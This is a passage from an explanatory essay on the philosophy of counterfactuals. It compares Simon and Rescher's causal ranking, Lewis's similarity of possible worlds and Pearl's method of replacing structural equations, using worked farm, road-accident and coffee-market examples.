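Now suppose that the wheat had not grown in that same good year. The price would have been high, since the price law still holds. But rain fell and the farmer sowed, and the growth law implies that wheat grows under those conditions, so we have to give up the rain, the sowing or the law. Ranking the facts by causal order does not determine which to give up, because rain and sowing have the same order and the law is not one of the facts.

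One choice is to rank the laws above all the facts, as Rescher's four ranks do. Then we must give up either the rain or the sowing, and since the two rank equally, we can conclude only that it would not have rained or the farmer would not have sown. If wheat needed only rain, we would have to conclude that if the wheat had not grown, it would not have rained. This is false if it means that a failed crop would have prevented the rain.

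It makes better sense as a statement about evidence, and people diagnosing faults reason this way. Crafa and Russo apply Rescher's method to a simplified model of the rover that Mars Pathfinder carried to Mars in July 1997. A few days into the mission, the spacecraft's computer began resetting itself, and engineers on Earth ran a replica for hours until they reproduced the fault. In the model, the rover enters an error state if it communicates with Earth in the dark. If we suppose that the error had not occurred and keep the laws, we conclude that it would have been light or that the rover would not have communicated with Earth. An engineer would want to check those conditions.

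The other choice is to keep the rain and the sowing and give up the growth law. The wheat would then have failed in spite of the good weather. This is the right answer for a government that considers burning the crop to raise the price, because a fire in August would not change whether it rained in April. Giving up the law here only means supposing that on this farm, in this year, something other than rain and sowing determined whether there was any wheat. This does not contradict botany, just as pushing down a barometer's needle does not refute any law of physics.

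According to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), most philosophers have followed David Lewis in this second choice. They imagine a "small miracle", a local violation of the laws of nature that brings about the supposed event and leaves the background unchanged.

We cannot get this result simply by moving all the laws below all the facts, because the example of the dry year would then go wrong. If we supposed that it had rained, we would keep both the sowing and the fact that no wheat grew, give up the growth law, and conclude that rain would have made no difference to the crop.

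The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, thinks that Simon and Rescher came close to his own definition of counterfactuals but could not reconcile an observed value of a variable with a different, supposed value. He writes that they lacked the operation of "wiping out" an equation. The farm example has four variables and four equations, two of which set the rain and the sowing. If we add the supposition that no wheat grew, we have five equations for four variables, and they contradict one another. A supposition about rain can replace the equation that set the rain, but one about wheat has to replace the growth equation, which describes a mechanism.

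In 1960, six years before Simon and Rescher's paper, Strotz and Wold had already described wiping out an equation, as Pearl (2014) recounts in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*.

Pearl's criticism is convincing against a ranking that puts every law above every fact, but not against Rescher's method in general. The method was made for contradictions between what people observe and what they suppose, and a finer ranking gives the same results as wiping out an equation. We can rank each mechanism below the facts about the variables it depends on, but above the fact about the variable it determines. From top to bottom, the ranking for the farm is then:

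1. whether it rained and whether the farmer sowed
2. the growth law
3. whether wheat grew
4. the price law
5. whether the price was high or low

If we suppose that it rained in the dry year, we give up "no wheat grew", because it ranks below both the sowing and the growth law. If we suppose that no wheat grew in the good year, we give up the growth law, because it ranks below the rain and the sowing. We keep the price law in both cases. Simon's algorithm already gives this order, since at each step it finds some equations and then solves them for the variables they determine.

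The finer ranking is still wrong for an engineer who wants to know what led to an error, because the engineer needs to keep the laws and reconsider the earlier facts. The right ranking therefore depends both on the equations and on whether the person asking is imagining interference with the system or wants to know how the system, working normally, could have produced a different result.

### What happens to Goodman's circle

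Goodman's definition was circular because he could not say which facts to keep without already knowing which counterfactuals were true. Under Simon and Rescher's rule, we decide whether to keep the fact that the match was dry by asking what determines whether a match is dry. We do not need to know first whether the match would have lit.

Someone could still insist that the match would have been damp. But to put dryness after lighting in the causal order, they would have to claim that some mechanism makes a match damp when it fails to light. We can look for such a mechanism, for example by striking matches in a vacuum and checking whether they get wet. We had nothing comparable to investigate under Goodman's definition.

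The rule also helps with Goodman's second problem, telling laws from accidents. If someone mistakes "all the coins in this pocket are silver" for a law, Rescher's four ranks lead to the conclusion that a copper penny would have been silver if it had been in the pocket. Requiring equations to describe mechanisms prevents this, because no known process in a pocket turns copper into silver.

The rule assumes a good deal of causal knowledge, some of it counterfactual. For example, the claim that growth and price have separate mechanisms means, in part, that the price law would still hold if something interfered with growth. So Simon and Rescher do not explain counterfactuals entirely without relying on other counterfactuals. But this is much less damaging than the circularity in Goodman's account, where judging the counterfactual about the match required having already judged it. Simon and Rescher's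 rule relies on general claims about matches, which people can test on other matches and may find to be wrong.

The assumption that mechanisms are separate can also be false. In *Modularity*, Cartwright notes that Simon's account of causal order requires that mechanisms can be changed separately, and argues that causality can exist without modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can change without the others changing. For example, if the government burned the crop, alarmed traders might start hoarding grain and setting prices in a new way. The price law would then fail along with the growth law, although nothing in the causal order suggests that it would.

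Variables that determine one another cause a different problem. In the market without price control, price and quantity have the same order. If the price had been 12 instead of 10, the demand equation, *q* = 100 − 4*p*, gives a quantity of 52, and the supply equation, *q* = 20 + 4*p*, gives 68. The causal order does not give either equation priority. Someone who knows that the government would have imposed the higher price can say that buyers would have bought 52 and that sellers would have had 16 left over. But that answer depends on knowing how the price came to be 12, which the causal order does not show.

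Rescher's theory concerns what people may infer from their beliefs. Crafa and Russo report that he thought this an advantage over possible-worlds theories, because a set of beliefs can be finite and even inconsistent. Simon's causal orderings also belong to somebody's model of a system. But a person who wrongly believes that a wet match is dry can follow the rule perfectly and conclude that the match would have lit if struck. It would not have lit, whatever anybody believed, and we have to refer to the match itself to explain why.

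## Judging counterfactuals by the similarity of possible worlds

Stalnaker's procedure of adding the antecedent to your beliefs and adjusting the rest shows which conditionals you should accept, but not which ones are true. In 1968 he held that whether a conditional is true does not, in general, depend on what anyone believes. To explain what makes a conditional true, he therefore replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world.

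A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, so every sentence is either true or false there, and none is both. The actual world is one of them. David Lewis believed that the others are as real as ours, but in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) he allowed that one could treat them as mathematical constructions without affecting the argument.

On Stalnaker's account, "if A were true, B would be true" is true when B is true in the world most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. A *selection function* picks this world for each antecedent. If A is already true, it picks the actual world, since no other world is as similar to the actual world as itself. If A is impossible, it picks an "absurd world" in which everything is true. Its choices must also fit a single ranking of worlds, so one world can't rank above another for one antecedent and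 below it for a different one.

We can have evidence about these worlds even though we cannot observe them. Stalnaker's example is wondering what would have happened if you had asked your boss for a raise yesterday. The selected world has the same history as the actual world up to yesterday, and the same boss with the same habits. If the boss's secretary tells you that the boss was in a foul mood yesterday, you have learned something about the selected world too.

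### Ties and endless sequences

Stalnaker's selection function always selects exactly one world, but there may not be a single closest one. Suppose that a world with Jones in North Carolina and a world with Jones in South Carolina are equally close to ours. The function still selects one of them, which makes one of Goodman's two Carolina conditionals true for no apparent reason.

There may also be no closest world. If a rod is 99 centimeters long and we suppose that it were longer than a meter, a world where it measures 101 centimeters is closer than one where it measures 110, one where it measures 100.1 is closer still, and so on without end.

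Lewis's version, first published in 1973, avoids both problems. A counterfactual is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer than every world where A is true and C is false. (It is also trivially true if A is impossible.) Neither Carolina conditional is true under this definition, because neither kind of world is closer than the other. It is true that the rod would have been shorter than two meters, because the 110-centimeter world is closer than any world where the rod is two meters or longer.

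The rod example still poses a problem for Lewis's account. By the same reasoning, if the rod had been longer than a meter, it would have been shorter than 100.1 centimeters, shorter than 100.01, and so on for every length above a meter. Each of these conditionals is true on Lewis's account, but no rod longer than a meter could be shorter than all of these lengths. One possible solution is to deny that a millimeter more or less affects closeness. Then there are closest worlds, tied with one another.

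### Why a longer antecedent can change the answer

Imagine the worlds arranged in rings around the actual one, with the most similar nearest the center. For Stalnaker's match, three positions are enough:

| Position | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Center (the actual world) | The match is dry, nobody strikes it, and it stays unlit |
| Inner ring | I strike the dry match, and it lights |
| Outer ring | I soak the match overnight and strike it, and it stays unlit |

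To judge "if I struck the match, it would light", we go outward from the actual world to the nearest world where I strike it. That world is in the inner ring, and the match lights there, so the conditional is true. The nearest world where I soak the match and strike it is in the outer ring, and the match stays unlit there, so "if I soaked the match and struck it, it would light" is false. Both judgments use the same ranking of worlds by similarity.

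Contraposition fails in a similar way. In Lewis's party example, Olga also goes to the party in the closest world where Boris goes. But the closest world where Olga stays away is farther from the actual world, and Boris goes to the party there.

The ranking also explains why we can often strengthen an antecedent safely. If I had flipped a switch, the light would have come on, and it would still have come on if I had flipped the switch while humming. On Lewis's account, we may add a condition to the antecedent as long as that condition might also have been true if the original antecedent had been true. Humming meets this requirement because I may well hum in some of the closest worlds where I flip the switch. Soaking the match before striking it does not, because I don't soak it first in any of the closest worlds where I strike it.

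### Nixon and the button

The account so far leaves open what makes one world closer than another. In 1973 Lewis relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the following example. If President Nixon had pressed the button that launches the missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Suppose that no nuclear war ever happens in our world. Then a world where Nixon presses the button and the mechanism fails is surely far more like ours than one where there is a nuclear war. Lewis's rule therefore seems to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no war.

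Lewis replied that the similarity relevant to counterfactuals need not be the kind that first comes to mind. He imagined a world where Nixon doesn't press the button, the launch system works perfectly and nobody could stop an attack. He also assumed *deterministic* laws, under which two worlds that obey the laws without exception are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Any world where Nixon presses the button must then either differ from the original world at all times or violate the original world's laws somewhere. The violation could be one of the small miracles mentioned earlier, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain.

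He compared four candidates:

| World | Violations of the original laws | Perfect match with the original world |
|---|---|---|
| War: extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the missiles launch | one small | the whole past, until just before he presses it |
| No miracle: Nixon presses the button without any violation of law | none | none, at any time |
| Failed signal: as in the war world, but the signal vanishes on its way to the missiles | two small | the same as in the war world |
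| Cover-up: the signal vanishes, and so does every trace of what Nixon did | one small and one very big | the whole past and almost the whole future |

The war world has to come out closest, and Lewis chose his standards to give that result. In order of importance, they are:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches perfectly as large as possible.
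3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match only approximately.

The first standard rules out the cover-up world. Its future matches the actual future perfectly, but only because separate miracles remove the fingerprint from the button, the click from a tape recording, the memory from Nixon's mind and the image from the light already travelling into space.

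The second standard eliminates the world without a miracle, because that world never matches the original exactly, even in the remote past. The war world and the failed-signal world match the original over the same region, so we compare them by the third standard. The failed-signal world requires an extra miracle, so the war world is closer to the original.

Fine's objection relied on the peaceful future of the failed-signal world. By the fourth standard, that future counts for little or nothing, because it matches the actual one only approximately. In that world, Nixon is still trembling, his gin bottle is emptier, and his memoirs may be more self-righteous.

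This answers Fine, but Lewis built the answer to fit the example, and he was open about it. He thought we should use the counterfactuals we are sure of to discover which kind of similarity governs them, rather than the other way around. Fitting a rule to known cases is legitimate, but the rule then has to get other cases right. Critics have asked why people would have evolved such an elaborate standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an argument by Michael Morreau, based on a theorem about voting, that there may be no satisfactory way to combine many respects of similarity into one overall ranking.

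Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* raises a problem for Lewis's use of miracles. If you had blinked once more just now, it seems that the distant past would have been the same and the laws of nature would still have been true. Under determinism, those two claims cannot both be right, because the past and the laws together imply that you did not blink. Lewis accepted the claim about the past, so he had to deny that the laws would still have been true.

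### Why the future depends on the past

If Nixon had pressed the button, the future would have been different, but the past would have been the same until just before he did it. Lewis could have written this into the rule by telling us to keep the past, make a smooth transition to the antecedent and apply the laws of nature from there. He admitted that this works well for most everyday examples. But it doesn't apply to "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about a particular time, and it excludes time travel by definition. He wanted the difference between past and future to come from facts about the world instead.

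Lewis's four standards of similarity do not mention past or future. He argued that the asymmetry between them arises because departing from the actual course of events is easier than returning to it. A few extra neurons firing would be enough to make Nixon press the button. Once he has pressed it, the event leaves widespread traces in light, sound, heat and memories, and an exact return to the actual history would require removing all of them. A small miracle is therefore enough for a world to share our past and then diverge, whereas a world with a different past would need a huge one to share our future.

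Lewis thought this was true of worlds like ours but need not be true of every world. In a world with a single atom, returning to the original course of events would be as easy as departing from it, and the future would depend on the past no more than the past depended on the future.

Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* (2001), argued that it does not hold in our world either. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at 8:05 the egg is cooked. If we run the laws backward from the state of the world at 8:05, events unfold like a film in reverse. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell.

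That reversed process depends on an enormous number of molecules moving in exactly the right way. Suppose we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backward again. They bump into their neighbors, which bump into others, and soon the converging waves no longer form. The egg stays in the pan. As we go further back, it cools and eventually rots, as a neglected egg normally does forward in time.

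In the usual direction of time, the same history begins long ago, when rotten slime forms in the pan. It gradually becomes less rotten, then warms up, and by 8:05 it looks like a freshly cooked egg. At that moment a small miracle moves a few molecules, and from then on this world matches ours perfectly. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, but she never did. According to Elga, Lewis wrongly assumed that without the cracking there would be no traces of it before the miracle. In this world all those traces are present, although they are misleading.

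So there are two worlds where Gretta does not crack the egg, each with one small miracle. One matches our past and the other our future, and Lewis's standards give no reason to prefer the first. If the two are equally close, we cannot even say that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05, because the second world has one.

Elga's argument depends on the plausible empirical claim that changing a few molecules is enough to disrupt the reversed process. Among all the microscopic states that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny, scattered fraction lead to the egg jumping up, so almost any small change leads to a normal outcome. The same should be true of the reverse of milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering.

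A defender of Lewis could rule out worlds with such extraordinary coincidences. But our own world is full of them when we view it backward in time, so the defender would have to specify which direction of time counts. That would build into the rule the difference between past and future that Lewis wanted to explain.

### The hat and the coin

Two other examples cause trouble for the fourth standard, even if we stipulate that the past stays the same. The first is from *A Counterexample to the Stalnaker-Lewis Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Tichý, 1976). Jones always wears his hat in bad weather. In fine weather he wears it or leaves it on the peg at random. Today the weather is bad, and he is wearing it. If the weather had been fine, he might or might not have been wearing his hat. But a fine-weather world where he wears it seems more like ours than one where he doesn't, so the similarity rule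 implies that he would have been wearing it.

The second example, which Michael Slote attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser in 1978, needs the opposite treatment. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) gives a version in which somebody tosses a coin and how it lands is a matter of chance. While the coin is in the air, you decline to bet on heads, and it lands heads. Most people would say that if you had bet, you would have won. This judgment holds fixed that the coin landed heads, even though it landed after you declined.

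If approximate similarity does not count, Lewis's rule gives the right answer about the hat. Worlds with and without the hat are equally close, so it is false that Jones would have worn it. But worlds where the coin lands tails are then as close as worlds where it lands heads, so the rule wrongly makes it false that you would have won. If approximate similarity does count, the rule gives the right answer about the coin and the wrong one about the hat. Lewis knew of both examples when he wrote that approximate similarity has "little or no importance", and he admitted that "different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why."

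A common explanation is that we keep the facts that are causally independent of what we are supposing. Your bet had no effect on the coin, so we keep the fact that it landed heads. Jones was wearing his hat because of the bad weather, so once we suppose fine weather, we have no reason to assume he would still be wearing it.

We can test this by changing the story. Suppose the person with the coin always catches it and tosses again when somebody accepts a bet. The coin still lands heads after you decline, but nobody would now say you would have won. The facts we could match are the same, and only the causal connection is different.

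Chance is not essential either. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites David Sanford's example in which, if someone had bought one more artichoke in the morning, everyone at dinner would have had one. We hold the number of guests fixed because buying an artichoke doesn't change how many people come.

Not everyone accepts the verdict about the coin. Slote, whose theory conflicted with it, suggested that you might have lost. Loewenstein also questions it in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, though she describes it as the consensus. But the verdict is hard to give up, as a similar case suggests. *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips 2007) describes a traveler who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of chance events unconnected with who was on board. The traveler's relief makes sense only if the plane would probably still have crashed with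 the traveler on board.

### What this concedes to causal order

If we need to know what depends on what before we can say which worlds are closest, then similarity relies on causal order and can't replace it. This matters most to Lewis, who also wanted to define causation using counterfactuals. It matters less to Stalnaker, who already thought that causal connections help make conditionals true by determining how possible worlds are related.

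Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* starts from the causal facts instead. If we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of your choice, we can say that if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the beginning of the universe would have been the same. This removes the conflict Dorr described.

The hat example also shows a weakness in Simon and Rescher's rule. Under their rule, we give up a belief only when it conflicts with something of higher rank. Jones's wearing a hat on a fine day conflicts with nothing, so we keep the belief that he is wearing one and reach the same wrong answer as we do with similarity. Tichý counted the hat as independent of fine weather, because fine weather does not influence Jones either way. To get the right answer, we have to ask whether the *variable* "hat on or off" depends on the *variable* "weather".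 It does, so we should set aside the fact that Jones is actually wearing a hat and reason from his habits, which don't determine whether he would wear one in fine weather.

### The case for similarity

The similarity account remains arguably the most popular one among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of its advantages is its logic. Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason proved that a short list of axioms and rules yields exactly the inferences that Stalnaker's truth condition makes valid. With such a system, we can check whether an argument is valid without knowing which worlds are close, just as we can check an ordinary argument without knowing whether its premises are true. Angelika Kratzer's premise semantics, a later descendant of Goodman's approach, has nearly the same logic.

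Lewis's account is also general, because its truth condition applies to any antecedent, including those about kangaroos without tails or a different law of gravity. Simon's method first requires a set of variables and an equation for each mechanism. People who could not write down an equation can still use Lewis's condition to explain what they disagree about.

But this generality has a drawback. Kratzer complained that the similarity theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp", and the coin is a good example. We have no doubt that you would have won, but this doesn't follow from the truth condition alone. A defender can reply that it was never meant to, and that causal independence is one of the things that make worlds close. On that view, we can accept Lewis's truth condition and still use a causal model to decide what would have happened to the coin.

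## Judging counterfactuals by replacing an equation

To judge a counterfactual with a causal model, we need a rule for adding the antecedent to the model. Judea Pearl's rule, which he thought Simon and Rescher lacked, is to replace the equation that determines the antecedent's variable with the supposed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

### Structural causal models

Pearl, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* (1999), builds a structural causal model from three sets:

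- *U*, the exogenous variables
- *V*, the endogenous variables
- *F*, the functions, one for each endogenous variable, which give its value once the other variables have theirs

Each function corresponds to a structural equation, with the variable it determines on the left and its input variables on the right. So each equation is assigned to a variable from the start, whereas Simon needed his algorithm to match equations to variables.

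With error terms added, the road model looks like this:

- *d* = 10 + *e*₁
- *a* = 5 + 2*d* + *e*₂
- *m* = 2 + 0.4*a* + *e*₃

The error terms stand for everything else that matters, such as icy roads or slow ambulances. They are the exogenous variables, *U*, while drinking, accidents and deaths make up *V*. A full set of values for *U*, written *u*, describes one situation, such as one region in one year. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through others, the equations have exactly one solution for each situation.

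To evaluate the counterfactual "*Y* would be *y* had *X* been *x* in situation *u*", we replace the equation for *X* with *X* = *x*, keep the values in *u*, and solve. The counterfactual is true if the solution has *Y* = *y*. Pearl writes the counterfactual as *Y*ₓ(*u*) = *y*. If we have only probabilities for the possible situations, the probability of the counterfactual is the total probability of those in which it is true.

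The definition handles Nixon's button without Lewis's four standards. We replace the equation that determined whether Nixon pressed the button and leave the wiring as it was, so the missiles launch. The signal would fail only if we also replaced a second equation, and the antecedent gives us no reason to do that. Pearl notes that we can still describe the method as ranking possible worlds by similarity, provided worlds with the same history count as equally similar.

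### How economists came to remove equations

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had most of the idea in 1943. As Pearl recounts, Haavelmo imagined a government that decides to hold national income fixed. He kept his equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the income equation, adding a term for government spending that varies as needed to keep income constant.

In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960), Wold and Strotz wanted to explain what it means to interpret a parameter causally in a system of simultaneous linear equations. They removed the equation altogether. This gives the same result for consumption as Haavelmo's method, but Haavelmo's method also shows how much the government has to spend.

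Few economists adopted the method of replacing an equation. In 1993 Pearl, and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, represented it with diagrams, in which removing an equation means erasing the arrows that point to a variable. Balke and Pearl applied it to counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (1995), partly to remind economists what their own models could do. By 1998 David Galles and Pearl, and separately Joseph Halpern, had worked out axioms for the resulting logic.

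### Three steps for an observed case

The definition assumes that we know the situation *u*, but people usually know only some of its effects. Balke and Pearl therefore start by inferring what they can about *u* from what happened. Suppose that in some region *d* was 10, *a* was 27 and *m* was 13, and we want to know what would have happened if *a* had been 17.

1. **Infer the exogenous values.** Drinking was exactly average, so *e*₁ = 0. The accident equation without its error gives 25, so *e*₂ = 2. The death equation without its error gives 2 + 0.4 × 27 = 12.8, so *e*₃ = 0.2.
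2. **Replace the equation.** Delete the accident equation and write *a* = 17.
3. **Recompute.** Drinking is still 10. Deaths are 2 + 0.4 × 17 + 0.2 = 9.

Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. We keep the error of 0.2 because whatever made crashes in this region slightly deadlier than usual would still have been there with fewer accidents. The error of 2 no longer matters because it appeared only in the equation we deleted.

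When the evidence fits several situations, the first step gives probabilities instead of values. In one of Pearl's examples, a captain signals two riflemen, A and B, if a court has ordered an execution. Both fire on the signal, and either shot is fatal. A may also fire out of nervousness. The prisoner is dead, and the question is whether he would have lived if A had not fired.

Suppose that the chance of a court order was one half and the chance of A firing from nerves was one in ten, independently of the order. (Pearl uses letters for both probabilities.) The prisoner's death depended on A's shot only if there was no order and A fired from nerves, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding the 0.5 probability of an order gives a total probability of death of 0.55. Given that he died, the probability that he would have lived if A had not fired is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or one in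 eleven.

### Observing a value and setting it

We can ask three similar-sounding questions about an accident frequency of 17: what to expect in a region where we *observe* it, what would happen on average if somebody *set* it at 17 everywhere, and what would have happened if it had been 17 in the region above, where it was actually 27.

To answer the first question, we condition on *a* = 17, which means we consider only the cases where *a* is 17 and leave every equation in place. Suppose that the errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and that drinking and other factors each account for half of the variation in accidents. Accidents are 8 below average, and our best guess is that low drinking explains half of that, or 4 accidents. Since each point of drinking adds two accidents, we expect *d* to be 2 below its average of 10, which is 8.

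| Question | *d* | *a* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| We observe *a* = 17 in a region we know nothing else about | 8 | 17 | 8.8 |
| Somebody sets *a* at 17 in every region (average result) | 10 | 17 | 8.8 |
| *a* had been 17 in the region where it was 27 | 10 | 17 | 9 |

We cannot answer the last question by conditioning on everything we know about the region, because no region has an accident frequency of both 27 and 17.

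The first two answers agree about deaths only because drinking affects deaths solely through accidents. In Balke and Pearl's example of a coffee market, the corresponding answers differ widely. Coffee usually costs $5 and households want 10 units of it. Stronger demand raises the price, and a higher price reduces the quantity people want and makes them buy more tea. Somebody who sees coffee at $7 should expect households to want 9.66 units, since a high price is usually a sign of strong demand. If the government fixes the price at $7, the price is no longer evidence of strong demand, and households want only 6.40 units on average.

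Suppose that households currently want 4 units of tea instead of the usual 8. If the price of coffee had been $7, they would have wanted 5.13 units of coffee. Low demand for tea suggests that coffee is cheap, which in turn suggests that demand for coffee is weak, and it would still be weak at $7. But if the demand for tea falls to 4 only *after* the government has fixed the price of coffee, the answer is 6.40 again, because the demand for tea is no longer evidence about the demand for coffee.

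Pearl explains the two sentences about Kennedy's assassination in a similar way. He treats the antecedent of the indicative as new evidence and the antecedent of the counterfactual as a change to the model.

An experiment can measure the average result of setting a variable, but it may not settle what would have happened to a particular person. In a drug trial, for example, half of the treated patients might recover, and so might half of the untreated. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. A treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. The trial cannot distinguish the two cases because, as Pearl points out, nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. To use the three steps here, we need to know how the drug works, not just how often patients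 recover.

### What counts as an intervention

Pearl's replacement is an operation on a model, and it does not depend on whether any real process could carry it out. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock wanted to describe the process itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions that they explored in 2003. A process *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if

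1. *I* is the only cause of *X*, so that *X* no longer depends on its earlier causes;
2. *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*;
3. nothing that affects *Y* by a route bypassing *X* is also a cause of *I*; and
4. *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, except those on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

Suppose officials want to know how the frequency of accidents affects the death rate among people involved in them. An advertising campaign may persuade some people to drive more carefully, but accidents still depend on drinking, so the campaign fails the first condition. A lower speed limit fails the second, because it makes accidents less deadly as well as less frequent. Crash barriers may fail the third if rich regions install them first, since those regions may also have better hospitals.

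Acting freely is not enough either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and then chooses to set a barometer's dial to match. The dial still correlates with the weather, although it doesn't affect it. The experiment would meet the third condition if a random device determined the dial's setting instead.

The conditions refer to causes, so someone who has no idea what a cause is could not learn it from them. But they do not refer to whether *X* affects *Y*, so an investigator can check them before knowing whether it does. Pearl's version requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including any that connects *X* to *Y*. This makes no difference when the model is given, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to use interventions to say what it is for *X* to cause *Y*.

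### Comparison with Simon and Rescher

Pearl traces the practice of modifying a model's structure to Simon's 1953 paper. He called his own theory "structural" in honor of the econometric models of the 1940s and 1950s, including Simon's.

Pearl's comments on Simon and Rescher's rule are less consistent. In 1995, Balke and Pearl wrote that Simon and Rescher would reach "essentially the same" solution as theirs to a version of the firing-squad example, because Simon and Rescher allowed only inferences from causes to effects. Four years later, Pearl wrote that Simon and Rescher had run into "unwarranted backward inferences" because they did not remove the equation.

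Each description fits one of the two rankings we tried on the farm. Suppose that the captain signaled, both riflemen fired, and the prisoner died, and ignore the possibility of a nervous shot. What if A had not fired? If we rank every law above every fact, we keep the law that A fires if and only if the captain signals, and conclude that the captain would not have signaled, B would not have fired either, and the prisoner would have lived. With the finer ranking, we give up that law instead, so B still fires and the prisoner still dies, as when we delete A's equation.

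The two methods can agree completely in a case like this because both keep whatever comes before the antecedent in the causal order. Balke and Pearl claimed that their method also works when variables determine one another, as price and quantity do in the coffee market, and that it makes probabilities easier to calculate. They draw two copies of the model that share exogenous variables, one for what happened and one for what we are supposing. Standard methods for probability networks can then carry evidence from one copy to the other.

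I think the example of Jones's hat shows a more important difference, because following Simon and Rescher's rule means wrongly keeping the belief that he is wearing it. A structural model needs an exogenous variable for the random choice he would make on a fine day. He does not make that choice in bad weather, so seeing him in his hat then provides no evidence about it. If we set the weather to fine and recompute, there is an even chance that he is wearing the hat, assuming he is equally likely to choose either way.

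The same three steps apply to Morgenbesser's coin. How the coin lands is exogenous, and we saw it land heads. If we replace "you declined to bet" with "you bet on heads" and keep the result of the toss, you win. If accepting a bet leads to a new toss, its result is a different exogenous variable and we have no evidence about it, so you might have lost. The steps therefore give the verdicts that Lewis could not get from a single policy on approximate similarity.

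Under equation replacement, we recompute every variable that depends on the antecedent, whether or not its old value causes a contradiction. We could amend Simon and Rescher's rule to first set aside all facts about variables later in the causal order, but we would still need something like the exogenous variables to keep the 0.2 in the road model.

Reasoning from a belief-contravening supposition has an advantage over replacing an equation when an engineer is looking for the cause of a fault, because deleting an equation blocks the inference back to earlier conditions. The supposition can also be any sentence. Most accounts based on interventions handle only simple antecedents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because "delete the equation for *X*" makes sense only if the antecedent gives particular variables particular values.

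### Which equation to delete

That instruction also assumes that we know which equation is the one for *X*. Take the symmetric form of the road model, without error terms. If we suppose that *a* is 17, algebra allows two choices and rules out only one:

| Equation deleted | Result when *a* = 17 |
|---|---|
| *d* = 10 | *d* = 6, *m* = 8.8 |
| *a* − 2*d* = 5 | *d* = 10, *m* = 8.8 |
| *m* − 0.4*a* = 2 | no solution, since the other two equations give *a* = 25 |

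Deleting the drinking equation implies that if there had been fewer accidents, people would have been drinking less. To rule out this conclusion, we need to know that the second equation determines accidents, which we can learn from Simon's algorithm. Pearl writes each equation with one variable alone on the left to record either the result of such an analysis or an assumption made in its place.

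We do not always need a causal order to judge a counterfactual. In Pearl's example of an electric circuit, somebody changes one resistor. We know which component changes, so we can alter the equation for that resistor and solve for all the currents and voltages without asking which causes which. But "if there had been fewer accidents" specifies only a value. We have to work out which mechanism must have been different, and we use the causal order to identify it as the one that normally determines accidents.

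Choosing the wrong set of equations can change the answer even if every equation fits the data. Substituting the accident equation into the death equation gives *m* = 4 + 0.8*d* + *e*₄, where *e*₄ = 0.4*e*₂ + *e*₃. For the region above, *e*₄ is 1, and *m* is again 13. But accidents no longer appear in the equation, so if we use it in place of the death equation and suppose that *a* had been 17, *m* stays at 13 instead of falling to 9.

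We can detect the substitution because the new error term contains the error from the accident equation, which makes the two errors correlated. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, attributes the success of methods for inferring causes from correlations to structures of laws whose exogenous terms are independent. By that standard, the original road model is better than the rewritten one. But independence does not always single out one order. If all the errors are normally distributed, equations that run from deaths to accidents to drinking can also have independent errors and fit the same data, so we need to know something about roads to reject them.

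In a market where price and quantity determine each other, Simon's algorithm does not assign either equation to a particular variable. Balke and Pearl had written the supply equation as the equation for price, so they could calculate the effect of fixing the price of coffee at $7 by deleting that equation. This correctly answers their question of how much coffee households would want. If the government held the price at $3, the same method would give a demand of 13.6 units, but the deleted supply equation implies that sellers would offer only 6 on average.

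## Predicting the effect of a change in structure

A government considering a seat-belt law wants to know what would happen to road deaths if the law were in force. All the records come from roads without the law, so to predict its effect from them, an analyst has to decide which of the old relations between drinking, accidents and deaths would still hold. The reasoning is the same as for any counterfactual, even though the law may still pass and make the antecedent true. If the legislature votes the law down, the same argument that supported "deaths would fall" supports "deaths would have fallen".

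### Changing a value, a coefficient or the list of variables

Suppose again that *d* = 10, *a* = 5 + 2*d* and *m* = 2 + 0.4*a*. If the police could hold accidents at 17, we would replace the accident equation with *a* = 17, as in an ordinary intervention. If carmakers instead introduced brakes that halved the effect of drinking on accidents, the accident equation would keep its variables, but the coefficient on *d* would fall from 2 to 1, giving *a* = 5 + *d*. The model has no variable for seat belts, so to include them we would add a new variable, write an equation that sets it, and add the variable to one of the old equations.

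| Change | New equations | *d* | *a* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| police hold accidents at 17 | *a* = 17 | 10 | 17 | 8.8 |
| better brakes | *a* = 5 + *d* | 10 | 15 | 8 |
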